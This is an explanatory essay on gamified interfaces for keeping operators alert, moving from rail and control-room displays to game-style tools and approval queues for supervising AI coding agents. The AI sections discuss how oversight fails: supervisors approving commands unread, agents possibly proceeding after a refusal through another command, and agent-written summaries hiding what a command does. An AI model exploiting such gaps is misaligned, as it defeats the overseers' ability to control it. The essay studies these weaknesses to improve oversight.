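On 9 February 2016, two commuter trains collided head-on on a single-track line near Bad Aibling in Bavaria, killing 12 people. The dispatcher had let both trains onto the same stretch of track, then hit the wrong button when he tried to warn the drivers. He admitted that he had been playing the game "Dragon Hunter 5" on his phone shortly before the crash, according to DW's *Bad Aibling dispatcher handed jail time*.

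The court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. *Train dispatcher in Germany jailed over crash that killed 12* (2016), an Associated Press story reposted by Mitra Mandal Global News, quotes the presiding judge, Erich Fuchs, as saying that the dispatcher's "thoughts were fixated on this game" and that he "had no resources left over for operational procedures". If Fuchs is right, the game caused harm partly by leaving the dispatcher unable to think clearly about the trains, and a rule about looking up regularly would not have prevented that.

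The dispatcher's lawyers argued that the trial had not proved beyond doubt that the game caused his chain of errors, Stol.it reported. *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling–Kolbermoor*, the report by Germany's railway accident investigators (the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung), attributes the collision to several mistakes he made with substitute signals, which let a train pass a signal that would otherwise stop it. It adds that incomplete feedback from the signalling equipment, rules that were hard to apply and inadequate local procedures made the collision more likely. The game was probably an important cause, but with clearer equipment the dispatcher might have caught his own mistake.

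The case is evidence about distraction, not designed gamification. The railway did not supply the game, and playing it "violated operational rules", as police told CNN (2016). The game had no connection to the signalling system, so it could not pause when a train approached. Nobody had chosen its length or difficulty to suit a dispatcher's work. The collision is therefore not evidence that a question every 15 minutes is dangerous.

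It is still a warning to designers, because an employer could easily supply something just as absorbing. Bier and colleagues describe an earlier "gamebox" by Verwey and Zaidel that combined trivia with Tetris. The gamebox improved driving on a monotonous test route, but they thought it could take the driver's attention off the road completely.

A supporter of gamification could instead argue that people on dull shifts find their own entertainment, and that a well-designed game might displace a worse one. Without CoastMaster, some of the bored young men in the simulator sang and fidgeted, and others swerved in their lane. The argument is reasonable for jobs in which operators already use their phones in secret, but it needs evidence that the official game replaces phone use instead of adding to it. Steinberger and colleagues could not provide that evidence because they did not let participants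 bring their phones into the simulator.

### Remedies without a game

A rest break is the obvious alternative. Atchley and colleagues, despite their results with the word task, say that stopping for a break or a nap is the best remedy for a tired driver. Unlike a side game, a break frees the operator from responsibility for the hazard while he recovers. The employer has to pay somebody else to watch during the break, or stop the machine.

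Switching to a different task may provide much of the benefit of a rest, at least for speed. In *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016) interrupted a dull monitoring task with a rest for some people and a different, harder task for others. Both groups slowed down less afterwards than people who monitored without interruption, though all three groups detected targets equally accurately. People found the harder task less boring than the monitoring.

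This is indirect evidence for rotating staff between posts, as airports do with screeners, because the experiment tested only one change of task in a laboratory. In a control room, two operators could take turns, with one watching the panels while the other does the paperwork that both would otherwise fit in between glances. At each handover, the departing operator may forget to mention a reading that has begun to drift. If operators switch very often, the lost information could outweigh the gain in alertness.

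Leaving part of the control to the operator requires no second person. A driver could steer while the car manages its speed, or plant operators could take manual control for a period in each shift, as Bainbridge suggested. Mishler and Chen note that the more engaging version of the job in Pop and colleagues' air traffic experiment only required people to click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. Even a small part in the real work may be enough to keep people engaged, at least for practised operators. People make mistakes at the controls, so this approach suits processes in which a clumsy adjustment does little harm.

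According to the studies that Bier and colleagues review, the effects of cold air and music wear off soon, and caffeine, food and exercise either require a stop or help for only 10 to 20 minutes. In their own study, drivers felt slightly less sleepy at the end of a trip with a passenger than at the start, whereas they still felt sleepier after a trip with the game. But they also noticed the fewest misplaced signs when they had a passenger, so conversation takes some attention too.

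A truck driver alone at night, half an hour from the next rest stop, has nobody to take over and is already driving manually. A spoken question every few minutes is probably better for him than silence, provided the questions stop when traffic gets difficult. He should still stop at the rest stop, because the benefit lasts only while the questions continue.

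## Should a control-room display look like a game?

A control-room display can usefully borrow clear visual features from games, such as a map that shows the whole situation at a glance. The case for adding a game's rewards is much weaker. Many designers in refineries, chemical plants and power stations want displays that look as little like a game as possible, and they can cite trials with working operators. But those trials tested how well operators handled a process upset and didn't measure how well they stayed alert through a quiet night.

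### The case for grey

Early computer displays had only eight colours on a black background, so designers often gave one colour several meanings. According to *Why Gray Backgrounds for DCS Operating Displays?* (Bullemer, Reising and Laberge, 2011), red might mean that a valve was closed, a pump had stopped, a reading was in alarm or a pipe carried oxygen. An operator who saw red had to work out which meaning applied.

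Bullemer and colleagues recommend a light grey background, with strong colours kept for abnormal conditions. Vessels and pipes then fade into the background, and alarms stand out. Grey also leaves more usable colours for the foreground than tan, green or blue, particularly for colour-blind operators. Bullemer and colleagues advise against using only shades of grey, although trade articles such as *Going Gray* (Lynch, 2020) describe standards that recommend monochromatic schemes.

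They also argue that light screens help people stay awake. Black screens reflected so much glare that companies dimmed their control rooms, and a dark room makes people sleepy on a 12-hour shift. With light screens, companies can turn the lights back up. This is a sensible response to drowsiness, but it doesn't make the work more interesting.

Designers often call this style "high-performance". EPRI's *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009), from the research institute of the US power industry, lists its main features. The display doesn't animate spinning pumps or splashing liquids. Alarm colours appear only on alarms. Each important reading appears against its normal range, because a bare number means little to an operator who has forgotten what is normal. Important readings also have a small trend chart showing how they have changed over time.

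Industry standards have made display design more systematic. The American standard ISA-101 dates from 2015 and covers displays for automated processes, according to ANSI, the national standards institute. The IEC's 2024 international standard has the same title, *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems*. It covers people's sensory and cognitive limits and sets out four levels of display. European countries have until September 2027 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it.

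Nuclear regulators ask for similar restraint. The NRC's guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces, NUREG-0700, recommend the simplest display that supports the task, with no extraneous text or graphics and a consistent meaning for each colour. A companion document, NUREG-0711, calls for designers to analyse operators' tasks and test the finished interface with operators. A points counter would be hard to justify under these guidelines because it gives no information about the reactor. Its designer would have to show that it helped in some other way, such as keeping operators alert.

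### What the operator trials found

The best-known trial took place in 2004 at Nova Chemicals' site in Joffre, Alberta, where 21 operators dealt with simulated upsets. Ten came from a plant with traditional displays, which showed one window per screen, and eleven came from a newer plant whose displays followed research by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a group of companies and universities led by Honeywell. Each group used a simulator of its own plant. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) reports that operators took an average of 10.6 minutes to deal with an upset using the newer displays and 18.1 minutes using the traditional ones.

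The ASM Consortium's *Effective Automation to Improve Operator Performance* (2007) breaks down the other results for the four upsets in the comparison.

| Upset | Noticed before alarm, traditional | Noticed before alarm, newer | Solved, traditional | Solved, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 2 | 0% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| Scenario 4 | 10% | 82% | 70% | 100% |
| Scenario 7 | 10% | 82% | 80% | 91% |
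| Scenario 8 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 81% |
| Reported average | 10% | 48% | 70% | 96% |

The last column actually averages 93 percent, but this hardly changes the conclusion. The difference in times is also unlikely to be due to chance. Errington and colleagues' test statistic implies that a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000, although they report less than one in 1,000.

However, the trial is weak evidence for grey screens. Errington and colleagues say the key differences between the displays were the number of views shown at once and the built-in trends. Nobody tested the newer layout in bright colours. The two groups also worked at different plants. The consortium found that they had similar experience, but other differences could have mattered. For example, if one plant's alarms came on sooner, its operators would have had less chance to notice a problem beforehand.

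The people behind the trial also had an interest in the result. Nova and the consortium it belonged to paid for the trial, and Honeywell sells control systems. Errington worked for a consultancy, Human Centered Solutions, where DeMaere had become a partner by the time they published. In Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006), Errington wrote that the newer displays could save a plant about $800,000 a year. The consortium's slides describe $800,000 as the median economic impact for the unit with traditional displays, which may mean the total cost of its upsets rather than the part that better displays would save. The trial's main results still circulate, for example in the trade magazine PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025).

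The EPRI trial was a fairer comparison in one respect, because the same people used both kinds of display. Eight operators at a coal-fired power station in Nebraska ran four simulated scenarios with their old displays and with new high-performance ones. Half started with the old displays and half with the new. The operators had years of experience with the old displays and only a 90-minute introduction to the new ones, which put the new design at a disadvantage.

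The new displays did not clearly change how long any scenario took. In the third scenario, a damper that controls the boiler's air supply got stuck. All four operators who started with the new displays noticed, and none of the four who started with the old ones did. A split this extreme would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, but it was one of several comparisons. On the second run, when everyone had already seen the scenario, two of four operators noticed the damper with the new displays and three of four with the old ones. Operators spotted another stuck damper faster on the old displays.

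In the hardest scenario, operators had to halve the station's output quickly after a pump failed. One operator lost all output with the old displays, and another did with the new ones. One operator missed a stuck turbine valve on the old displays, and two missed it on the new ones.

The operators' comments were much more favourable than these results. They particularly liked the trends, because they had no time to build a chart during an emergency. PAS, which wrote the report, also had a stake in the outcome. It designs displays for industrial plants, and it based the new displays on *The High Performance HMI Handbook*, which it had published in 2008.

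Together, the two trials give fairly good evidence that overview screens and built-in trends help operators during an upset. They can't show whether a plain display keeps operators alert, because the operators knew they were taking a test and something went wrong every few minutes.

### The case for a game-style control room

Supporters of gamification begin their case with quiet shifts, which these trials left out. *World of Workraft*, a thesis on industrial control systems, argues that operators do important work but often feel bored and unengaged because the job is passive. It also says companies worry that the next generation of operators, who expect more from software, may not want to work with today's systems. The project studied control rooms and future operators, built a prototype, asked users to evaluate it, and produced recommendations for designing gamified control systems.

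This is a good way to find out what future operators would enjoy, but not whether they would notice a fault. Users' opinions of a prototype also depend on what they are used to. In the EPRI trial, operators who had used only the old displays suggested almost no improvements, while those who tried the new displays first had many complaints about the old ones. Operators might likewise reject a good game-style display because it is unfamiliar, or come to accept a bad one.

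ABB, which sells control-room workstations, also uses recruitment as an argument in its brochure *The control room levels up*. It admits that gamification is "currently a buzzword" but thinks it can attract younger workers and motivate operators to optimise their processes. An article on Mälardalen University's website (2018) similarly suggests that slick interfaces could help employers attract people who grew up with games.

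Recruitment matters for safety because operators get tired when a plant can't hire enough of them. But a well-designed screen might attract recruits without awarding points. Rewarding operators for optimising a process is riskier, because someone with a good production score has a reason not to slow the plant down when a reading looks odd. Most supporters of grey displays would accept ABB's main principle for the interface, which is to "simplify, simplify, simplify".

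### Working out what a game element adds

Martinie and Palanque offer a way to examine a game element before anyone builds it. They break a job into its smallest steps and record whether the person or the computer does each step and what information the step needs. On the Mackworth clock, the operator looks at the dot, recalls where it was, compares the two positions and judges whether the jump was normal. The operator then decides whether to press the button, presses it if necessary, and memorises the new position.

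When the display shows the dot's previous position, the operator no longer has to memorise and recall it. The game of keeping the mouse pointer on the dot also requires the operator to look at the pointer, compare it with the dot, decide whether to move it, and move it. None of these added steps involves judging how far the dot jumped. Martinie and Palanque had not tested the game on people.

The same method works for a more realistic example. Suppose a chemical company adds a "streak" counter to a display to keep its operators interested. The counter shows how long the operator has kept a reactor vessel within two degrees of its target temperature, alongside the longest streak at the plant.

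| Step | The real job | What the streak adds |
|---|---|---|
| See | The temperature, its trend and the position of the cooling valve | The counter, the record and the edges of the two-degree band |
| Decide | Whether the temperature is drifting, and whether a fault is causing it | Whether the streak is in danger and worth protecting |
| Do | Adjust the cooling, investigate or call a colleague | Adjust the cooling early enough to save the streak |

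If the operator looks at the counter for two seconds every minute, he spends 24 minutes of a 12-hour shift on it. The conflict in the last row is more serious. Suppose the cooling pipe slowly becomes blocked and the temperature starts to rise. The operator opens the valve a little to save his streak, and again an hour later. The temperature looks perfect until the valve is fully open and he has no cooling left to add. The rising temperature was a warning, and he kept his streak by removing it without finding the cause.

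A careful operator would notice the valve's position and might make the same adjustments without a game. The designer could pause the streak whenever the valve moves outside its usual range, but the operator would then have to understand why it had paused. The method is useful because it reveals such conflicts early, but it can't predict how often operators would put the streak first. A list of steps also doesn't show that a quick glance is easier than a difficult diagnosis.

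A trend chart looks much better under the same analysis. It adds one more thing to look at, but the operator no longer has to remember earlier readings or chart them himself. Showing the dot's previous position on the Mackworth clock applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

### Why games fit simulators better

The blocked cooling pipe could be a good lesson in a simulator. An instructor could block the pipe and, knowing the cause, award points only to trainees who diagnosed it correctly. Trainees could also face several faults in an afternoon, and a mistake would damage nothing.

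Companies already sell training games of this kind. Process Online's *Gamification speeds process operator learning* describes one that teaches operators to run a distillation process, with scores and instant feedback. In a pilot with customers, all respondents said the game suited their training needs, and 75 percent said it had shortened their learning time. These results are encouraging, but they are customers' opinions of the game and don't measure how well they later ran a real plant.

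Researchers use games partly because professional operators are hard to recruit for experiments. *Novices as models of expert operators* explains that the NRC has therefore worked with a university that uses students instead. Rancor, a simplified simulator of a nuclear power plant, makes such research easier. Players start with the plant shut down, bring it up to power and earn revenue from the electricity. Lew, Ulrich and colleagues (2017) report in *Applications of the rancor microworld nuclear power plant simulator* that people with no expertise can learn to run it competently within an hour. *Rancor*, the paper that introduced the simulator, presents it as a cheap way to do psychological research that would be less feasible with more complex systems.

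*The Development and Evaluation of Attention and Situation Awareness Measures* (Ulrich, 2017) compared students with professional operators on Rancor. The two groups performed similarly overall, but the operators did noticeably worse on the first trial. Ulrich thinks habits from real plants probably got in their way. The operators had better situation awareness, which Ulrich measured by freezing the simulation and asking questions about the plant's state. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) also used Rancor to compare students with professionals.

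Ulrich's results suggest that students can help researchers narrow down a set of display designs, but that professionals should test the final one. They also show that two people can score about equally well at running a simulated plant even though one understands its condition better. That understanding may matter most when something unfamiliar goes wrong. If habits from a real plant contributed to the operators' poor start, trainers have reason to worry that habits from a game might also hurt performance in a real plant.

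### Clarity without rewards

Many strategy games have a small map in the corner of the screen, so a player who is fighting in one place can see trouble in another. The overview screens at Nova had much the same purpose. Errington and colleagues wanted operators to keep a broad view of the plant while working on one part of it, to reduce the risk of attentional tunnelling. A high-performance indicator that shows a reading against its normal range is a little like a health bar. These features would help an operator who has never played a game, because they show the condition of the plant.

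An overview display helps the operator monitor the system, while points, streaks and rankings mostly show him how well he is doing. A designer can tell the two kinds of feature apart by asking what an operator who didn't care about winning would lose without a given feature. That operator might miss a fault without the overview, but he wouldn't need the streak counter.

Rewards can also undermine the purpose of a grey display. If the screen flashes gold whenever somebody breaks a record, a flash no longer means that something is wrong. The designer could make the score small and grey, or show it only at the end of the shift. That would make it less distracting, but it would probably do less to keep anyone awake.

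A badly designed display can be confusing even if it has no rewards. One of the new displays in the EPRI trial showed readings from the station's eight coal pulverisers as points around a circle, so that an unusual reading would distort the shape. But the station normally ran only seven pulverisers, so the display looked like Pac-Man even when everything was fine. With four switched off, one operator said, it looked like a "squashed bug". PAS decided to replace the circles with rows of simple indicators.

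A company that still wants to try rewards could start in a simulator. ABB reports that Shell's Nyhamna gas plant already uses a simulator to test every change to its automation system before approving it. Operators could work long, quiet simulated shifts with only occasional faults, using a good plain display with and without a score. The company could then see whether the score helped them notice faults and find their causes. If the score only made the shifts more enjoyable, it might still be worth keeping, provided operators missed no more faults with it than without it.

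## Are game-like interfaces suitable for supervising AI agents?

Game-like interfaces can help people see which AI agent needs attention, but there is much less evidence that they help people judge whether the agent's work is right. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Coding agents keep asking questions, requesting permission and handing over finished work, so a programmer supervising several at once usually has too much to check, unlike a control-room operator on a quiet night.

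### What the games show and what they hide

The developer Ido Salomon built AgentCraft, which looks like a real-time strategy game, in which a player directs dozens of units around a map. In his February talk *AgentCraft*, Salomon (2026) gave "cognitive overload" as the reason, because someone running 25 agents soon loses track of them.

Salomon demonstrated the tool in a later talk with the same title, *AgentCraft* (2026). Each unit is a live session of a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The map represents the user's files, with folders as places and files as rooms, so the user can see where each agent is working. A side panel summarises what the agents are trying to do, and a change list records which agent made each change and when. The agents also suggest jobs, called "quests", such as testing or tidying the code, and the user starts one with a click.

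Most of these game elements are useful because they show the state of the work rather than the user's score. But the map shows only where an agent is, so the user has to open the change list to find out what it did there. An agent that fixes a spelling mistake may appear in the same room as one that deletes a security check. The map can also mislead users about the scope of a change, since a one-line edit to a shared settings file might affect the whole program but appear as a single unit in a single room.

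Pixel Agents, a simpler interface by the developer Pablo De Lucca, turns each Claude Code session into a character in a pixel-art office. The character types when the agent is writing code, reads when it is searching files, and shows a speech bubble when it needs an answer or permission. Without it, according to QOSHE's *This Pixel Art Game Solves 1 of AI Coding's Most Annoying Problems* (2026), someone running two or three sessions has to hunt through separate windows of fast-moving text, and an agent may stop to ask a question that nobody notices for minutes or hours.

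The office doesn't show what the character is typing, so a good edit looks the same as a damaging one. The speech bubbles can also be wrong. Claude Code's logs don't clearly record when an agent is waiting, so the software infers this from clues such as how long the agent has been idle. According to the software's documentation, this "often misfires", so a supervisor who trusts the bubbles could leave an agent stuck for an hour.

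A third tool, Age of Agents, shows sessions as settlers who walk to the forge to edit files and to the mine to run commands. Tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, pile up in a storehouse like a harvest. This is an odd choice because tokens usually cost money, and an agent stuck repeating the same steps would fill the storehouse quickly.

The games do make supervision more pleasant. In *Watching a game simulation to understand what my AI agents are up to*, Belshaw plans to show Age of Agents on an old iPad. The agents' text scrolls by uncomfortably fast, and the game is calmer while still showing which agents need attention. That is a reasonable use for a second screen, as long as the user still reads the agents' work before accepting it.

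*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of such a display. Its interface also puts agents at desks in a pixel-art office, but clicking on a desk opens detailed logs, a timeline and the agent's files. Eight people answered questions about recorded agent runs, such as how long a step took or which files the agent produced. They averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93 percent right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with an ordinary dashboard. One very low score on the dashboard accounts for part of the gap in accuracy.

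These gains may have come mostly from AgentGUI's better-sorted logs rather than its office. Testing the office's effect would require comparing AgentGUI with a version that has the same logs but no office. The participants were also looking up facts in finished runs and were told where to look, whereas a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong before knowing which question to ask.

### Why faster switching stopped helping

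Strategy gamers learn to jump between units with a keystroke. In AgentCraft, the space bar takes the user to the nearest agent that needs help, perhaps with approving a plan or answering a question. Salomon found that fast switching let him run more agents, "but only for a short amount of time", because he could hold only so many ideas in his head before he got tired. In a June talk, *We're the bottleneck, but we don't have to be* (2026), he called watching the agents "exhausting" and said that even five pieces of work are very hard to review at once. This is one developer's experience, but he was promoting the tool and so had reason to report the opposite.

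This may happen because searching for the next waiting agent, though tedious, gives the supervisor short rests from making decisions. Suppose she needs 10 seconds to find each agent and 20 seconds to judge its request. She handles 120 requests an hour and spends 40 minutes judging them. If the space bar cuts each search to one second, and she starts enough extra agents to fill the time saved, she handles about 171 requests an hour and spends 57 minutes judging them.

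Salomon responded by handing much of the supervision to an agent as well. In a "campaign", the user describes a goal, and one agent divides up the work and oversees the others. The agents work inside a software container that isolates them from the rest of the computer. "I don't care what they're doing because it's containered," Salomon told the audience. The container limits the damage while the agents work, but it gives no protection once the user adds the agents' code to a real product.

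The user therefore still has to review the results. AgentCraft helps by bundling the changes with the reasons for them, plus screenshots and videos. A video can show that a login page works, but not that the page stores passwords safely. Salomon also suggests having agents build ten versions of a feature and picking the best, but a user who picks from the videos will choose the version that looks best.

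Automated supervision has some experimental support. Zhao and colleagues had small AI models produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's chart, then had a larger model check the results and send back comments. After one check, one model's completion rate rose from 44 to 78 percent, and the strongest model's rose from 92 to 98 percent. The completion rate measured only whether the files existed. Still, automating the check for missing files spares the supervisor a dull task that a game would not make easier.

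### A dancing penguin and a "Board of Shame"

When people who oversee AI design their own screens, some ask for game elements. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes workshops with 12 experienced graders from computer science and psychology. The graders had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves, which they later judged inefficient. Some felt bored, tired or useless.

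In groups of three, they then designed a better interface on paper. All four groups considered progress bars, though one group later removed theirs. Another group added a "Board of Shame", where graders could share funny or strange student answers. One member said it would be "extremely motivating". A third group drew a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer appeared.

The penguin is the most worrying of these. Faas and colleagues warn that relating to an AI as if it were human may meet a social need but can lead to bias, over-reliance or emotional attachment. A simpler problem is that if the AI decides which answers are good, the grader sees the AI's verdict in the dance before she has read the answer. She may then look for reasons to agree.

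The Board of Shame could help by giving graders a reason to read closely, but it would draw them to bizarre answers, where they expected the AI to struggle. An ordinary-looking answer given two marks too few would not get onto the board, although that mistake could make a student fail. Some graders had already admitted to choosing the tests that were easiest or most fun to check.

The effect of a progress bar depends on what it measures. A bar that fills up as the grader opens tests encourages her to open all of them quickly. Faas and colleagues note that even showing the number of unchecked tests could overwhelm people or make them think they had to regrade everything. Two groups instead used bars for smaller goals, which could include checking every student just below the pass mark. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests so that graders wouldn't be drawn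 into regrading each one. The workshops didn't test whether any of these designs helped people find errors.

### What helped eight tutors

A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors at work on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors described the work as "boring" and "tedious". In week 9 the researchers made six changes.

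| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by features such as length | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat with a comment for the others | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Tutors valued it but wanted it more often |
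| AI behaviour change | Revised the assistant once, using the tutors' comments | Made the purpose clearer, but tutors wanted continuing changes |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Tutors discussed it little, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student | Made some corrections more direct but did little to connect tutors with students |

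None of these awards points. The filter gave tutors more choice over their work, and peer sharing was similar to the Board of Shame but plainer. The tutors had already been sharing odd conversations privately, so the new page gave them an official place to do something they enjoyed.

However, the tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before using them to change the assistant, so the comments changed it only once. A tutor who reported a bad explanation in week 10 could not see whether the next student got a better one. The tutors also had no agreed standard for good behaviour by the assistant. One realised they had flagged something as a problem in one chat and its opposite in another.

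Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't fix this. Somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave, and the tutors' corrections have to reach the assistant. A points counter could easily have hidden the problem, because a tutor might have reached level 5 after 50 comments while the assistant stayed the same. One tutor called giving feedback on the assistant's misbehaviour "a dopamine hit", so real influence can be rewarding without a game.

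The study is small, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. It measured how they experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Their responses are also hard to interpret, because they praised the sense of community, yet all but one gave the task the same rating as before, or a lower one, for how social it was. Faas and colleagues suggest that having some contact with coworkers made the tutors notice how little they had.

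### A game-style approval queue

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives a more demanding test than whether supervisors enjoy an interface. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue there that a supervisor can reduce risks effectively only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what results from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
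- **Self-control:** she can pay attention, make a decision and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

Suppose a software company builds an approval queue in the style of AgentCraft and adds a score, a feature Salomon's talks don't propose. When an agent requests approval to run a command, a card shows the agent's portrait and a one-line summary. The supervisor presses one key to approve and another to refuse. She earns 10 points for each card she clears, and a streak grows as long as no agent waits more than 30 seconds.

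The queue gives the supervisor causal power only if the agent stops when she refuses a command, rather than going ahead after a timeout or getting the same result with a different command. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference "pseudo-options".

The main weakness of game-like interfaces is that the supervisor may not be able to tell what the agent is about to do. A summary such as "Clean up old files" might mean deleting temporary files or the only backup of a customer database. The supervisor needs to see the actual command, the files it affects and whether anyone could restore them. If the agent writes the summary, she is also relying on the agent's own description to judge its plan.

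The game is most likely to help with self-control. Sterz and colleagues say oversight fails when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and a more engaging queue might prevent that. But they also list exhaustion and time pressure as obstacles, and the 30-second streak adds to both.

The score weakens the supervisor's intention to decide carefully, because she earns the same 10 points for a careless decision as for a careful one, and a careful decision puts her streak at risk. If she has to explain each refusal in a text box, approving becomes the quickest way to score. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar effect without points, in which people may let a bad decision stand if overriding it means filing a report.

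Since all four conditions have to hold, extra alertness cannot make up for a vague summary. The company could show the full command, drop the points and the timer, and make refusing as easy as approving, which would leave a fairly plain queue, perhaps with a map beside it. These changes would also be fairer to the supervisor. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible only if they meet the first three conditions, but the company's records would show her approval even if she could not have known what she was approving.

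### Do people read what they approve?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom admitted approving commands without examining them. One said that a long exchange with an agent could consist mostly of replies such as "yes" and "no". Another scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked. A third checked closely at first but stopped once the agent seemed to be doing a good job. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same complacency with much older machines.

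Counting approvals would not show how often supervisors approve requests without reading them. Suppose 10 requests in every 1,000 are harmful. A perfect supervisor approves 99 percent of requests, and one who approves everything without reading approves 100 percent. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests are harmful, and the easiest way to know is to plant some, as airports do with fictional weapons.

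Dissanayake and colleagues did this with code. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent set up to make certain mistakes. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it had a defect that the test didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

People fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often the wrong kind. For example, one program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

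A game that counted checks would have given most of these people high scores. A game that rewarded speed might have done more harm. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, which would look like inactivity on a screen full of busy characters.

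Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results matter for Salomon's argument that gamers already have the skills to manage agents. He mentions children who use AgentCraft, and someone who dropped out of college over StarCraft and now does productive work with AgentCraft. Gaming may well teach people to divide their attention among many units, but it doesn't teach them how a refund should work.

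The experiment also suggests that one good result is enough to make people relax again after a visible failure. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, however, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

A software company could plant errors in its own review queue. It would also need to include correct code, to count false alarms, and to remove every planted error before the code reached customers. The errors should be silent ones, because the tests already catch the others. Feedback might help reviewers improve. Participants in the experiment fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results, though practice could also explain the rise. Detection rates in real work may be lower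 than either figure, because two thirds of the experiment's tasks contained a defect and people miss more defects when defects are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, as Sterz and colleagues explain. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the article, overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

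The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the electricity supply and systems that grade students. AI in many medical devices counts as high-risk under a separate part of the Act. Ordinary coding assistants are not on the list, so most users of AgentCraft and Pixel Agents have no duties under Article 14.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply these rules from 2 August 2026 to uses on the list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A company should check which timetable is in force.

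Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't ban maps, characters or points. But a provider who adds a cartoon character to a high-risk system would have to explain how it helps people avoid over-relying on the AI.

### Code edits, power lines and patients

A programmer can usually undo an agent's edit, because version-control software keeps earlier versions of the files. If a supervisor misses a bad edit and a colleague finds it the next day, the team may lose an hour of work. A playful interface that causes a few more of these mistakes could still be worthwhile if it helps people work faster or keeps them interested.

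Whether a game-like interface is suitable depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone, not on the kind of agent. A coding agent might email every customer or publish a password, and nobody can undo either. A programmer can easily fix a mistake in a medical pump's code before the pump runs it, but can't undo a wrong dose the pump has given.

Suppose an agent helps run a power grid and asks to disconnect a line for maintenance. If the neighbouring lines are already heavily loaded, disconnecting it may overload them and cut off power to a town. Operators can reconnect the line afterwards, but they can't undo the harm people suffered during the blackout. A nurse can likewise lower a dose that an agent has raised, but can't remove the drug already in the patient's blood. Before approving the dose, she needs to know the patient's weight, other medicines and recent test results. If pressing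 the space bar moved her straight to the next patient, it would be easier to mix patients up.

According to Faas and colleagues, people can oversee an AI by reviewing its work afterwards, watching it in real time or setting limits in advance. Reviewing afterwards suited the tutors and suits most code edits, but it comes too late to stop a wrong drug dose. When people watch in real time, their attention tends to drift, and some events are too fast for them to intervene. A supervisor with only a fraction of a second to override a command has very little causal power, however alert she is.

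Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's alertness. A hospital could make its software refuse any dose above a safe maximum, whoever approves it, and require a second person to confirm unusual doses below that. A map of the ward could still show which patients have requests waiting. A nurse could approve the agent's spelling corrections with the space bar, as long as they were always in a separate queue from the doses.
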